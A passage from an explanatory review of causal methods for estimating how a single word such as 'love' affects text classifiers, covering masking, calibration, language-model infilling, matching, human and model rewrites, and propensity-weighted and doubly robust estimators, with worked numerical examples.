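Masking can still distort predictions when the value is zero. If as many reviews flip from positive to negative as from negative to positive, the share of each label stays the same. The measure also ignores score changes that don't change the label, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.70, which would matter a great deal to an average effect. A high value can reflect correct classification rather than an artefact. A single insult can make a comment toxic, so removing random words from toxic comments would lower the toxic share even for a perfect classifier.

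Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its raw scores, the numbers that it converts into probabilities. If z is the list of raw scores for a text with missing words, MCal replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants. With two classes this comes to six numbers. An algorithm chooses them so that the corrected scores for x′ predict the class that the classifier gave to the complete text x. The fitting problem is convex, which means that the algorithm cannot get stuck on a second-best solution.

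The language results come from medical question answering, not sentiment or toxicity. Sridhar and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The bias was 0.161 on MedQA and 0.189 on MedMCQA. MCal reduced it to about 0.001 and 0.009. Retraining the model on texts with missing words gave 0.170 and 0.152, and deleting the words instead of replacing them gave 0.150 and 0.259. Part of MCal's advantage comes from fitting a separate correction for each rate of removal. With one correction for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining.

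MCal's procedure would have to change before it could be used on "love". Its corrections cover removal rates in steps of 10%, but one word in a 200-word review is only 0.5%, so the nearest correction is the one for complete texts. The user would need to fit a new correction on texts with a single word masked, using words other than "love". MCal pulls the output for the masked text towards the verdict on the full text, so if it were fitted on reviews with "love" masked, the fitted correction would cancel the effect being measured. The corrected output also has a different meaning, since it estimates how likely the full text was to get a positive verdict, not what probability the classifier gave it. The output for the original text should therefore go through the same kind of correction before the two outputs are subtracted.

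### Filling the gap with a language model's guesses

Averaging over a language model's guesses for the gap avoids the mask altogether. If p(w | rest) is the probability of word w given the rest of the text, the output for the text without its word becomes

f̄(rest) = Σ p(w | rest) × f(rest with w in the gap)

where the sum runs over all words in the vocabulary. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging of this kind is the only way of removing a feature that agrees with the axioms of probability. If f gives the probability of a positive label for a complete text, the sum gives the probability of a positive label for someone who can read everything but the hidden word.

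A hidden word is not the same as an absent one, however, because the guesses include the original. Let q be the probability that the language model gives to "love", and A the average output over all the other guesses. Then f̄ = q × f(original) + (1 − q) × A, and

f(original) − f̄ = (1 − q) × [f(original) − A]

The more predictable a word is, the smaller its measured effect, regardless of how the classifier responds to it. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98 in "a good stepping stone", so the measured effect is about 2% of the difference in the brackets. BERT guessed the missing word correctly about half the time on sentences from film reviews, and more often on two other datasets.

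Excluding the original word from the guesses and rescaling the probabilities of the others would remove the factor (1 − q). Pham and colleagues object that when the original word is predictable, the other guesses are all implausible, so the classifier would again receive strange inputs.

*Double Trouble* also compared the filling method with plain deletion and found no evidence that filling was better. An earlier study had favoured filling, but it tested each method by using BERT to replace the words the method rated highest and measuring how far the output fell. When Pham and colleagues deleted those words instead, the deletion method scored higher, so each method did best on the test that used its own kind of edit.

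They then tried fairer tests. In one, they removed the top-rated 10% of words from SST-2 and retrained the classifier, reasoning that a better ranking should lower accuracy more. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with the deletion method's ranking and to 76.2% with the filling method's. When they removed more words, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The words that the deletion method rated as important also overlapped more with those that people had highlighted.

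Part of their explanation is that a single missing word does little harm. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film-review sentences, 4.9 on a version of SNLI, and 1.1 on a reading-comprehension dataset with about 300 tokens per text. Deleting about half of the tokens lowered it by 16 to 26 points. With that much missing, filling the gaps improved explanations slightly but consistently on the retraining tests. Hase and colleagues measured accuracy without retraining and found that filling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, so the evidence is mixed even for filling many gaps.

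The figure of 1.1 points is encouraging for long reviews, but it does not settle whether the classifier responds to "love" or to the edit. Accuracy does not measure changes in the classifier's output that leave the predicted label the same, and the effect Frees and Pollack report for "love" is only 2.9 points.

### Necessity and sufficiency in hate speech detection

The best argument for filling comes from work on hate speech. To study how classifiers use words for groups of people, Balkır and colleagues scored each word for necessity and sufficiency, as Cheng and colleagues did, but used the classifier's prediction instead of the label. For a good classifier, "women" in "I hate women" should have high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, since mentioning women is not hateful.

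For a text x with the verdict y, they define the necessity of a word as

P( f(c with the word changed) ≠ y | c contains the word, f(c) = y )

where c is a random text close to x. Sufficiency is the corresponding probability for inserting the word into nearby texts that lack it and have the opposite verdict. In practice, their program replaces random sets of words in x itself. For necessity each set includes the word, and cases with fewer replacements count for more. For sufficiency each set leaves the word out, and the score reflects how often the verdict survives.

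They generated the replacements with GPT-2 rather than BERT, because BERT kept proposing the same few common words. GPT-2 can fill a gap with a phrase of up to seven tokens, and they first trained it on about 130,000 texts that people had labelled as neutral. A model trained on all kinds of comments might complete a sentence about women with an insult, and the classifier would then respond to the insult.

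The scores predicted real errors. For one classifier, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" had 0.29. That classifier labelled 78% of neutral or friendly statements about Muslims as hateful, compared with 2% of those about women.

Balkır and colleagues then repeated the calculation using masks instead of the generated phrases. The table gives each word's necessity for six BERT classifiers, which they trained on three datasets with labels for either hate speech or abuse in general.

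| Training data and label | "women", phrases | "women", masks | "Muslims", phrases | "Muslims", masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Twitter dataset, hate | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| First Twitter dataset, abuse | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Second Twitter dataset, hate | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Second Twitter dataset, abuse | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Reddit dataset, hate | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
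| Reddit dataset, abuse | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

They conclude that masks preserve the overall trends, and the ranking of the classifiers is almost the same. But every necessity score is lower with masks, and one falls from 0.54 to 0.19. Using masks therefore hardly changes which classifier appears to rely most on a word, but it can affect the measured size of the effect more than anything else in the set-up.

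The generated phrases don't necessarily give the right size. One of them replaced the group in "I hate [group]" with "crying", a harmless object, whereas a mask leaves the object open. Some of the extra necessity may come from the content of the phrases. The sufficiency scores changed by at most 0.01, which is surprising because they give the most weight to texts in which most of the words have changed, where masks should look strangest.

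### Where the inserted word goes

Prepending a word, unlike masking one, involves a choice of position. Opinions in film reviews tend to come near the end, according to *Language-Independent Sentiment Analysis Using Subjectivity and Positional Information* (2019), which describes a classifier that gives words more weight the later they occur. A model that had learned this pattern might respond less to "love" at the front of a review than in a closing sentence.

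Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a model that makes a decision about a document in a single pass. In documents of about 600 tokens, the model was right 57.6% of the time when the relevant evidence was at the start, 35.0% when it was in the middle and 41.8% when it was at the end. A version with further training scored 68%, 36% and 60%. The samples were small, and the first version's gap between middle and end is within the margin of error, but both versions did best when the evidence was at the start. If a sentiment classifier behaves like this, prepending "love" would overstate the effect the word has in its usual position.

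No one seems to have directly measured how a word's position changes its effect on sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but the experiment is simple. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) inserts meaningless filler at the beginning, middle or end of a document and measures how much the model's numerical representation of the document changes. A researcher could similarly insert "love" before the first sentence, between two sentences halfway through or after the last sentence, and compare the average change in the classifier's output for each position. If the three averages differ much, the effect measured by prepending the word applies only to the start of a review.

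### Subtracting the effect of neutral words

The most direct way to check for an edit effect is to make the same edits with words that carry no sentiment. This check requires only the classifier's outputs.

1. List neutral words about as common in the collection as "love", with the same number of tokens. "Scene" might do for film reviews. "Time" would not, because of "waste of time".
2. Prepend each neutral word to the texts that lack "love", and average the change in output. Call this R₀.
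3. In each text that contains "love", leave it in place and mask a neutral word close to it, using as many masks as "love" would have needed. Average the original output minus the masked output, and call this M₀. Compute M on the same texts, leaving out any that have no suitable neutral word.
4. Subtract:

adjusted ATE = p × (M − M₀) + (1 − p) × (R − R₀)

In the earlier example, a quarter of the reviews contained "love", M was 0.06 and R was 0.01, so the ATE was 0.0225. Suppose that masking a neutral word lowers the output by 0.02, so that M₀ is 0.02, and prepending one lowers it by 0.015, so that R₀ is −0.015. Subtracting M₀ from M and R₀ from R gives an adjusted ATE of 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.025, or about 0.029. The unadjusted ATE was more than a fifth lower because it included the classifier's response to odd input.

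The outputs on the original texts cancel in the subtraction. R − R₀ is the average output with "love" at the front minus the average output with a neutral word there, and M − M₀ is the average output with a neutral word masked minus the average with "love" masked. Both texts in each comparison have the same kind of edit, so any response they share also cancels, including the response to a mask itself, to a stray opening word, and to the shift of every later token by one place. The control is close to a version of MCal that keeps only the constant b, except that it subtracts from probabilities instead of raw scores.

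Using many neutral words also shows how much the edit effect varies. A researcher can compare the change from prepending "love" with the changes from prepending each of 99 neutral words. If "love" had no more effect than a neutral word, it would have a 1% chance of producing the largest of the 100 changes. If its change is near the middle of the 100, the average effect of prepending it is not evidence that the classifier responds to the word.

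The control cannot remove the part of the edit effect that is specific to "love". At the front of "a tired script and a bored cast", "love" can be read as a verb with the rest of the sentence as its object, but "scene" cannot. Masking a verb damages a sentence differently from masking a noun, so the neutral words should be the same part of speech where possible. A mask may also fail to hide the word. After "the two of them fall in", a model trained to predict missing words may treat the mask much as it would treat "love", which makes the measured effect too small. Matching the neutral words on how easily BERT can guess them would help, though few neutral words are as predictable as "love" is after that phrase.

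Subtraction also works badly near the limits of the scale. If a review already has an output of 0.99, no word can raise it by more than 0.01, but a word can lower it by much more. Even a neutral word might lower it to 0.95. Repeating the calculation with log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), which have no upper or lower limit, would show whether the result depends on such reviews.

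## Do matching, human edits or model rewrites give better pairs?

Subtracting the effect of neutral words makes the comparison fairer, but the edited texts are still odd and unlabelled. Matching avoids both problems by pairing a sentence containing the word with a real, unedited sentence that has similar surrounding text and a different word in its place.

### Matching sentences in similar contexts

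Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, used matching to separate words that affect a label from words that merely accompany it. For each sentence s containing the word w, their program removes w and uses BERT to turn the five words on either side into a numerical representation. It then searches the sentences that lack w for s*, the one with the most similar context around some other word. The estimated effect of w is

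τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

where the sum runs over the N sentences containing w, and the label y is 1 for positive and −1 for negative. Half of τ is the difference in the share of positive labels. Since the sum covers only sentences that contain the word, τ estimates the ATT on the label.

In one of their pairs, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, so the pair adds 2 to the sum. Another pair matches "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair adds 0. If most pairs for "spielberg" are like this, the name tends to appear in positive reviews but doesn't make them positive.

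Matching measures the difference between two words, as swapping "hate" for "love" does. For example, the program matched "fun" with "unfunny". The matched sentences can also differ outside the ten words of context, and some match poorly even within those words.

Wang and Culotta therefore didn't rely on τ alone. Annotators sorted words that correlate strongly with a label into genuine and spurious ones, and a second classifier learned to predict each word's group using τ, the similarity of the matches and a few other features. The table gives this classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random genuine word above a random spurious one. Guessing would give 0.5.

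| Sentences from | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the other dataset for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets (toxicity) | 0.686 | 0.744 |

This is a moderate success, given that every word in the test correlated strongly with the label. But it isn't evidence that τ is the right size. On film reviews, the word classifier gave more weight to the average similarity of the matches (1.3) than to τ (0.8). Many of the mistakes were on words too rare to have good matches.

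### Human edits

A dataset may not contain a good match for a text, but people can write one. For the dataset *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews to change one aspect and keep everything else the same. Food, service, ambiance and noise could each be positive, negative or unmentioned. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The edits expanded 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Five people then rated each text from one to five stars, and five checked the aspects. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

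The treatment here is a concept, such as food quality, not a word. The workers could use any words they liked and often rewrote much of the review, so the data contain no estimates for individual words such as "terrible" or "excellent".

They do contain people's ratings of both versions, which observational data never have. These ratings make it possible to compare the effect on the label with the effect on a classifier. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for the human raters and for a BERT model trained to predict their ratings.

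| Aspect | Change in people's rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two columns are well aligned for food and noise, but BERT's response to service is about 45% larger than people's. Unless the columns cover rather different reviews, BERT relies on service too heavily. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless consider the two columns well aligned.

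The main purpose of *CEBaB* is to score methods that explain classifiers. For each pair, the true change in the classifier's output is f(edited) − f(original). An explanation method must predict that change without access to the edited text, and its error is the average distance between the predicted and true changes. Abraham and colleagues used three distances: one measures errors in the direction of the change, one in its size, and one in both.

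The simplest of the seven methods tested, a crude form of matching, did best overall. It picks a random real review whose aspects have the desired values, and uses the classifier's output for that review in place of its output for the edited one. Several of the other six methods use the classifier's internal representations, but only two of the six did as well as matching on any of the three distances.

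The drawback of human edits is the labour. The star ratings alone came to about 75,000. A study of one word could be much smaller, since a program can make the edit and people need only label the results. If "love" raises the share of positive verdicts by 3 percentage points, and the verdicts on the two versions differ in 10% of pairs, the standard error with n pairs is about √(0.10/n). A sample of 1,000 pairs would then give a 95% interval of ±2 points. Labelling that many pairs is practical for one word but not for each word in a whole vocabulary.

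### Rewrites by a language model

A language model can do the editing far more cheaply. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a *CEBaB* review and hold the others fixed. They compared the resulting change in a classifier's output with the change the human edit produced. Averaged over five classifiers and the three distances, the error was 0.32 when the prompt had no examples and 0.30 when it had three. A small model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, and a review chosen at random from those with the desired value for the aspect gave an error of 0.66. Averaging over ten rewrites or ten matches reduced the errors to between 0.24 and 0.29 for rewrites and to 0.46 for the best matching method. However, matching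 was up to 1,000 times faster.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *LIBERTy*. They built three artificial datasets: medical self-reports, job applicants' personal statements, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. In each, a set of equations determines the values of at least eight concepts, and GPT-4o writes a text from those values. To get the counterfactual text, they change one concept, use the equations to update any concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and author persona. Measured against these texts, rewrites had an average error of 0.55, while the best matching method had 0.34. Matching also put the effects of two changes in the right order 74% of the time, compared with 49% for rewriting, which is about chance.

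They say this is because the reference texts in *CEBaB* are themselves edits, which language models imitate well, especially when the texts are short. But their own benchmark may similarly favour matching, because the matches come from the same generator as the reference texts. Each method did best on the test that most resembled it, as deletion and filling did in Pham and colleagues' experiments.

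The two benchmarks also define the effect differently. In *LIBERTy*, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, so the reference effect includes those consequences. Studying a single word usually means holding the rest of the text fixed, which is closer to what *CEBaB* does. The failure of rewrites on *LIBERTy* therefore matters more for studying gender in job applications than for studying "love" in film reviews.

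### Rewriting twice

Language models also make changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting the spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each text twice. If a text has the attribute, the model first removes it and then puts it back. If the text lacks the attribute, the model adds it and then takes it out. The estimate compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

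text with the attribute: f(removed, then restored) − f(removed)

text without it: f(added) − f(added, then removed)

Averaging the first line gives the ATT, and averaging over all texts gives the ATE.

To see why the side effects cancel, split the rest of the text into A, which rewriting never changes, and S, which it may change, such as spelling and tone. Reber and colleagues make two assumptions:

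1. Every rewrite draws a new S from the same distribution, whether it adds the attribute or removes it.
2. The output is a sum, f = g(T, A) + h(S), so S has the same influence with the attribute as without it.

Take a text with T = 1 and original style S₀. The first rewrite has the output g(0, A) + h(S₁) and the second has g(1, A) + h(S₂). Their difference is

[g(1, A) − g(0, A)] + [h(S₂) − h(S₁)]

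The first bracket is the true effect, because a perfect edit of the original would leave h(S₀) in both outputs, where it cancels. The second bracket averages to zero because S₁ and S₂ come from the same distribution. Comparing the original with a single rewrite replaces the second bracket with h(S₀) − h(S₁), which doesn't average to zero if the rewrites are better spelled than the originals.

Reber and colleagues tested this on IMDb reviews with a reward model, a program that scores a language model's responses. They estimated the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which should be zero, and added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares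 the original with the first rewrite and gives an effect of −2.0. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the errors became more common, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

They also estimated the effect of a review's length on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using samples of IMDb in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The double-rewrite estimate was near zero throughout. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero but drifted downwards, so the correction was small on this classifier. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

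The cancellation fails if adding the attribute has different side effects from removing it. A model might remove "love" by cutting a clause but add it by writing a new, enthusiastic sentence, and the difference in enthusiasm would count as part of the word's effect.

It also fails if the second rewrite alters the style further. Spelling correction doesn't cause this problem, because the first rewrite leaves no errors for the second to fix. But suppose each rewrite makes the prose a little blander and so shifts the output by e. For texts that originally had the attribute, the version with it has been rewritten twice and the version without it once, so the estimate is off by e. For the other texts, the version without the attribute has been rewritten twice and the version with it once, so the estimate is off by −e. If p is the proportion of texts that originally had the attribute, the error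 in the ATE is (2p − 1) × e, which has the same form as the error from masking and prepending.

The second assumption is doubtful for a classifier that outputs probabilities, which are bounded at 0 and 1. If it fails, the method measures the effect of the attribute in prose that GPT-4o has polished. Some texts also have no sensible counterfactual. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative again, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

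### Other comparisons between edited texts

Rewriting the original once in each direction solves the problem of repeated passes. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of how AI reviewers score scientific papers, compares a positive and a negative rewrite of the same paper by the same model. Both versions have gone through one pass, so any change that rewriting makes regardless of direction cancels out. For "love", the model would produce one version with the word and one without it.

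In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases as the control. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was therefore sensitivity to any change of wording. They then repeated an earlier study of clinical advice that had reported effects of gender and style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and none of the five involved gender.

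This test is strict because paraphrases can alter the meaning, and the clinical dataset had only 100 cases. The result also matters less for average effects than for counts of changed answers. If a model's output varies erratically with rewording, many answers will change, but the increases and decreases in its output will largely cancel in an average. For example, Yang and colleagues found that in short biographies of professors and nurses, making the subject female lowered one model's log-odds for "professor" by about 0.5, a highly significant shift, but changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

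They recommend that the paraphrase change as many tokens as the edit under study. On one of the clinical questions, 6% of answers changed when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% changed when paraphrases changed 60%. For a single-word edit in a long review, a matching paraphrase would change one other word, making it nearly the same as the neutral-word control.

Automatic checks can discard some bad rewrites, but *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, notes that a rewrite may pass the checks and still change something it shouldn't. Its analysis requires such errors to be small relative to the intended effect. This is easier to achieve for the food in a restaurant review, which has an effect of almost two stars, than for a word with an effect of 3 percentage points.

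### Word replacement in toxicity scoring

Toxicity classifiers often react to words such as "gay" or "Muslim", which abusive comments mention frequently but which aren't abusive themselves. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, score a word by how much the predicted toxicity falls when a language model replaces it with another word that fits:

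score(w) = average of [f(s) − average of f(s′)]

The outer average is over the sentences s that contain w, and the inner average is over the versions s′ of each sentence with w replaced. This is the filling method again, averaged over the treated texts.

Under certain assumptions, a word w that merely accompanies toxicity can be proved to score at most 0.25. The proof defines a word's toxicity rate as the share of sentences containing it that are toxic, and gives each sentence the rate of the word in it with the highest rate. It also assumes that the replacement for w has a lower rate than the highest-rate word in the rest of the sentence, and that every toxic sentence containing w has another word with a higher rate than w.

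In the toxic sentences, the worst word is then one of the others, so replacing w changes nothing. In the remaining sentences, a share of 1 − p, replacing w can lower the score by at most p. Hence

score(w) ≤ p × (1 − p) ≤ 0.25

with the maximum at p = 1/2.

Real classifiers don't score a sentence by its worst word, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them. The last assumption also fails for hateful sentences that contain no offensive words, such as a demand that some group be sent back where it came from. The limit of 0.25 is loose when the effects of interest may be a few percentage points, and a score below it doesn't show that a word is harmless.

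In experiments with seven classifiers on each of two datasets, the replacement scores for five group words all stayed below 0.25. For "gay", logistic regression predicted a toxicity of 0.470 on one dataset, while the replacement score was 0.167. Madhavan and Wadhawan present such gaps as a reduction in bias, but they compare a level of toxicity with a change in it. On the other dataset, one classifier predicted exactly 0.269 for all five words, which is presumably its output for any text without an informative word. If so, it wasn't reacting to the groups at all, and its replacement scores were only between 0.003 and 0.033 because this constant had been subtracted. The replacement score is still the better measure of a word's effect on a classifier, but using it doesn't make the classifier less biased, and a score of 0.167 for "gay" is itself a sizeable bias.

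### Which pairs suit which question

For measuring the effect of a single word on a fixed classifier, masking and prepending with a neutral-word control are still the best methods. They change only one place in the text, so any unintended change is confined to that place, and they take almost no work or compute. Matching would bring back the confounding that editing removes. A language model asked to remove "love" might well replace it with "adore", which would hide most of the effect.

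Showing people both versions of a text gives the most direct evidence of how a word affects their verdicts. Matched contexts use labels that already exist, so they are a cheap way to choose which words to test this way.

A concept such as good service has no fixed wording, so a search-and-mask rule can't add or remove it. Model rewrites, done once in each direction or twice in succession, are a practical way to measure its effect on a classifier at scale, preferably with a few hundred human edits as a check. Measuring its effect on people's verdicts requires new ratings for the edited texts, which Abraham and colleagues collected.

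## How is the word's effect separated from the words around it?

Researchers who have no labels for the edited texts must remove confounding before they can estimate a word's effect on the label.

In an invented collection of 2,000 reviews, half are warm in tone and half are cold. Tone stands for X, the rest of the text. "Love" occurs in 40% of the warm reviews and 10% of the cold ones. Without the word, 80% of warm reviews and 30% of cold ones are positive, and the word raises both shares by 3 percentage points.

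| Tone | Contains "love" | Reviews | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | yes | 400 | 332 | 0.83 |
| Warm | no | 600 | 480 | 0.80 |
| Cold | yes | 100 | 33 | 0.33 |
| Cold | no | 900 | 270 | 0.30 |

Of the 500 reviews with "love", 365 (0.73) are positive. Of the 1,500 without it, 750 (0.50) are positive. The raw difference is 0.23, but the true effect is 0.03. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020), a review of ways to use text to remove confounding, calls this raw difference the naive estimator. The extra 0.20 comes from tone. 80% of the reviews with "love" are warm, compared with 40% of the others, and warm reviews are 50 percentage points more likely to be positive (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20).

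Anyone with this table can find the word's effect by comparing reviews of the same tone. Real reviews aren't labeled with their tone, so a program has to infer it, and everything else that matters, from the words.

### Why the direct estimate can inherit the error

The direct estimate trains a model g on the labels and averages g(X, 1) − g(X, 0). Suppose the model is a simple sum, with a starting value, b points for a warm tone and d points for "love". For any given b, the value of d that fits the labels best (by least squares) is

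d = 0.23 − 0.4 × b

because the two groups differ by 0.23 in their labels and by 0.4 in their share of warm reviews. If b has its true value of 0.50, then d is 0.03. If b is 0.40, d rises to 0.07, and if the model ignores tone altogether, d is the full 0.23. Whatever credit the model fails to give to tone goes partly to "love".

*RieszNet and ForestRiesz* (Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues, 2021) gives two common reasons for such errors, regularisation and the selection of some features over others. Regularisation penalises large coefficients during training so that the model doesn't fit noise. A language model may also misjudge the tone. If it gets the tone right in 80% of reviews and its mistakes are random, the best predictions it can make from its judgement of the tone and the word give a direct estimate of 0.17.

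A model can classify reviews accurately and still give a poor estimate of a word's effect. With b at 0.40, the model predicts 0.81 for warm reviews with "love" and 0.74 for warm reviews without it. For cold reviews, it predicts 0.41 and 0.34. These predictions classify every review the same way the true probabilities would, but the estimated effect of "love" is more than twice the true effect.

### Weighting by propensity

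Another approach needs no model of the labels. It estimates the propensity e(X), the probability that a text contains the word given the rest of the text, which is 0.4 for warm reviews and 0.1 for cold ones. It then gives more weight to texts where the word's presence or absence is unlikely according to e(X).

Consider the average of T × Y / e(X). Among texts with the same X, a share e(X) contain the word and the others contribute zero, so the average for that X is

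e(X) × E[Y | X, T = 1] / e(X) = E[Y | X, T = 1]

Averaging over X gives E[Y(1)], under the assumptions of consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding. The same steps with (1 − T) / (1 − e(X)) give E[Y(0)]. Subtracting one from the other,

ATE = E[α₀(Z) × Y], where α₀(Z) = T / e(X) − (1 − T) / (1 − e(X))

The ideal weight α₀ is positive for texts with the word and negative for texts without it.

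| Tone | Contains "love" | Weight | Positive reviews | Weight × positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | yes | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 332 | 830 |
| Cold | yes | 1/0.1 = 10 | 33 | 330 |
| Warm | no | −1/0.6 = −1.67 | 480 | −800 |
| Cold | no | −1/0.9 = −1.11 | 270 | −300 |

The last column adds up to 60, and 60/2,000 is 0.03, the true effect. The weights work because they give the reviews with "love" and the reviews without it the same mix of tones. The 400 warm reviews with "love" count as 1,000, and so do the 100 cold ones. The reviews without "love" also count as 1,000 warm and 1,000 cold.

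Frees and Pollack cite a classic theorem that if adjusting for all of X removes the confounding, adjusting for the single number e(X) does too. This makes the method attractive for text, because two reviews with nothing else in common can go in the same group if "love" was equally likely in both.

However, the estimate then relies heavily on rare texts. Each positive cold review with "love" adds 10/2,000, or half a percentage point, to the estimate. The number of such reviews would typically vary by about five by chance alone, which would shift the estimate by more than 2 percentage points when the effect itself is only 3.

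Lin and colleagues give different weights for the effect on the treated (ATT). Each text with the word gets 1/p, where p is the share of all texts that contain it, and each text without it gets −e(X) / (p × (1 − e(X))). Here p is 0.25, so every review with "love" gets a weight of 4, while warm and cold reviews without it get −2.67 and −0.44. The estimate is again 0.03, and no weight is larger than 4.

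### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct estimate and adds a correction based on the model's errors:

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) Σ α(Zᵢ) × (Yᵢ − g(Zᵢ))

The correction averages the differences between the model's predictions and the actual labels, using the weights from the previous method. If the model overestimates the effect of "love", it will predict too many positive labels among some reviews that contain the word, and these errors lower the estimate.

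If a model ignores tone and predicts 0.73 for every review with "love" and 0.50 for every review without it, its direct estimate of the word's effect is 0.23. The next table shows the correction with the right weights.

| Tone | Contains "love" | Average error | Weight | Reviews | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | yes | 0.83 − 0.73 = 0.10 | 2.5 | 400 | 100 |
| Cold | yes | 0.33 − 0.73 = −0.40 | 10 | 100 | −400 |
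| Warm | no | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | −1.67 | 600 | −300 |
| Cold | no | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 | −1.11 | 900 | 200 |

The products add up to −400, so the correction is −400/2,000 = −0.20, and the estimate is 0.23 − 0.20 = 0.03. Without the weights, the correction would have been zero, because the errors on reviews with "love" average zero (400 × 0.10 = 100 × 0.40), as do the errors on the others. The large weight on cold reviews with "love" keeps the errors from canceling out. Bansal and Sharma describe this as the errors on a minority group adding up in the correction term.

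Now suppose the model is right and the weights are wrong. Someone who overlooked tone would estimate a propensity of 0.25 for every review, which gives weights of 4 and −1.33. Used alone, these weights give the raw difference of 0.23. In the doubly robust estimate, the model's errors average zero in each of the four groups, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate stays at 0.03.

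A short derivation covers every case. The steps that led to the propensity formula work for any function f of the text in place of Y:

E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)] = E[α₀(Z) × f(Z)]

Let g₀ be the true expected label. By this identity, the direct estimate averages E[α₀ × g] and the true effect is E[α₀ × g₀]. The correction averages E[α × (g₀ − g)], because labels average g₀. Adding the direct estimate to the correction and subtracting the true effect leaves

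error = −E[(α − α₀) × (g − g₀)]

The error is a product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero, and if both are small, it is smaller than either. In one case in the table below, the model and the estimated propensities are both partly wrong: the model gives tone 0.40 instead of 0.50, and the propensities are 0.35 and 0.15 instead of 0.4 and 0.1.

| Model of the labels | Weights | Direct | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
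|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores tone | right | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| right | ignore tone | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| underrates tone | underrate tone | 0.07 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| ignores tone | ignore tone | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

In the third row, the doubly robust estimate is the most accurate of the three but is still off by 1.8 points, more than half the true effect. In the last row, the correction does not reduce the error.

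### Learning the weights without dividing

One can get the weights by training a classifier to predict whether the word is present and then inverting its probabilities. But a classifier that predicts the word well can still produce bad weights. If the true propensity is 0.40 and the classifier outputs 0.41, the weight is 2.44 instead of 2.5. If the true propensity is 0.02 and the classifier outputs 0.01, the error is the same size, but the weight is 100 instead of 50. Chernozhukov and colleagues and *Imputation is all you need* (2026) both warn of this instability when propensities are close to zero. It is a particular concern with text because, as Bansal and Sharma point out, a word such as "kill" has almost no chance of appearing in a comment about a happy event.

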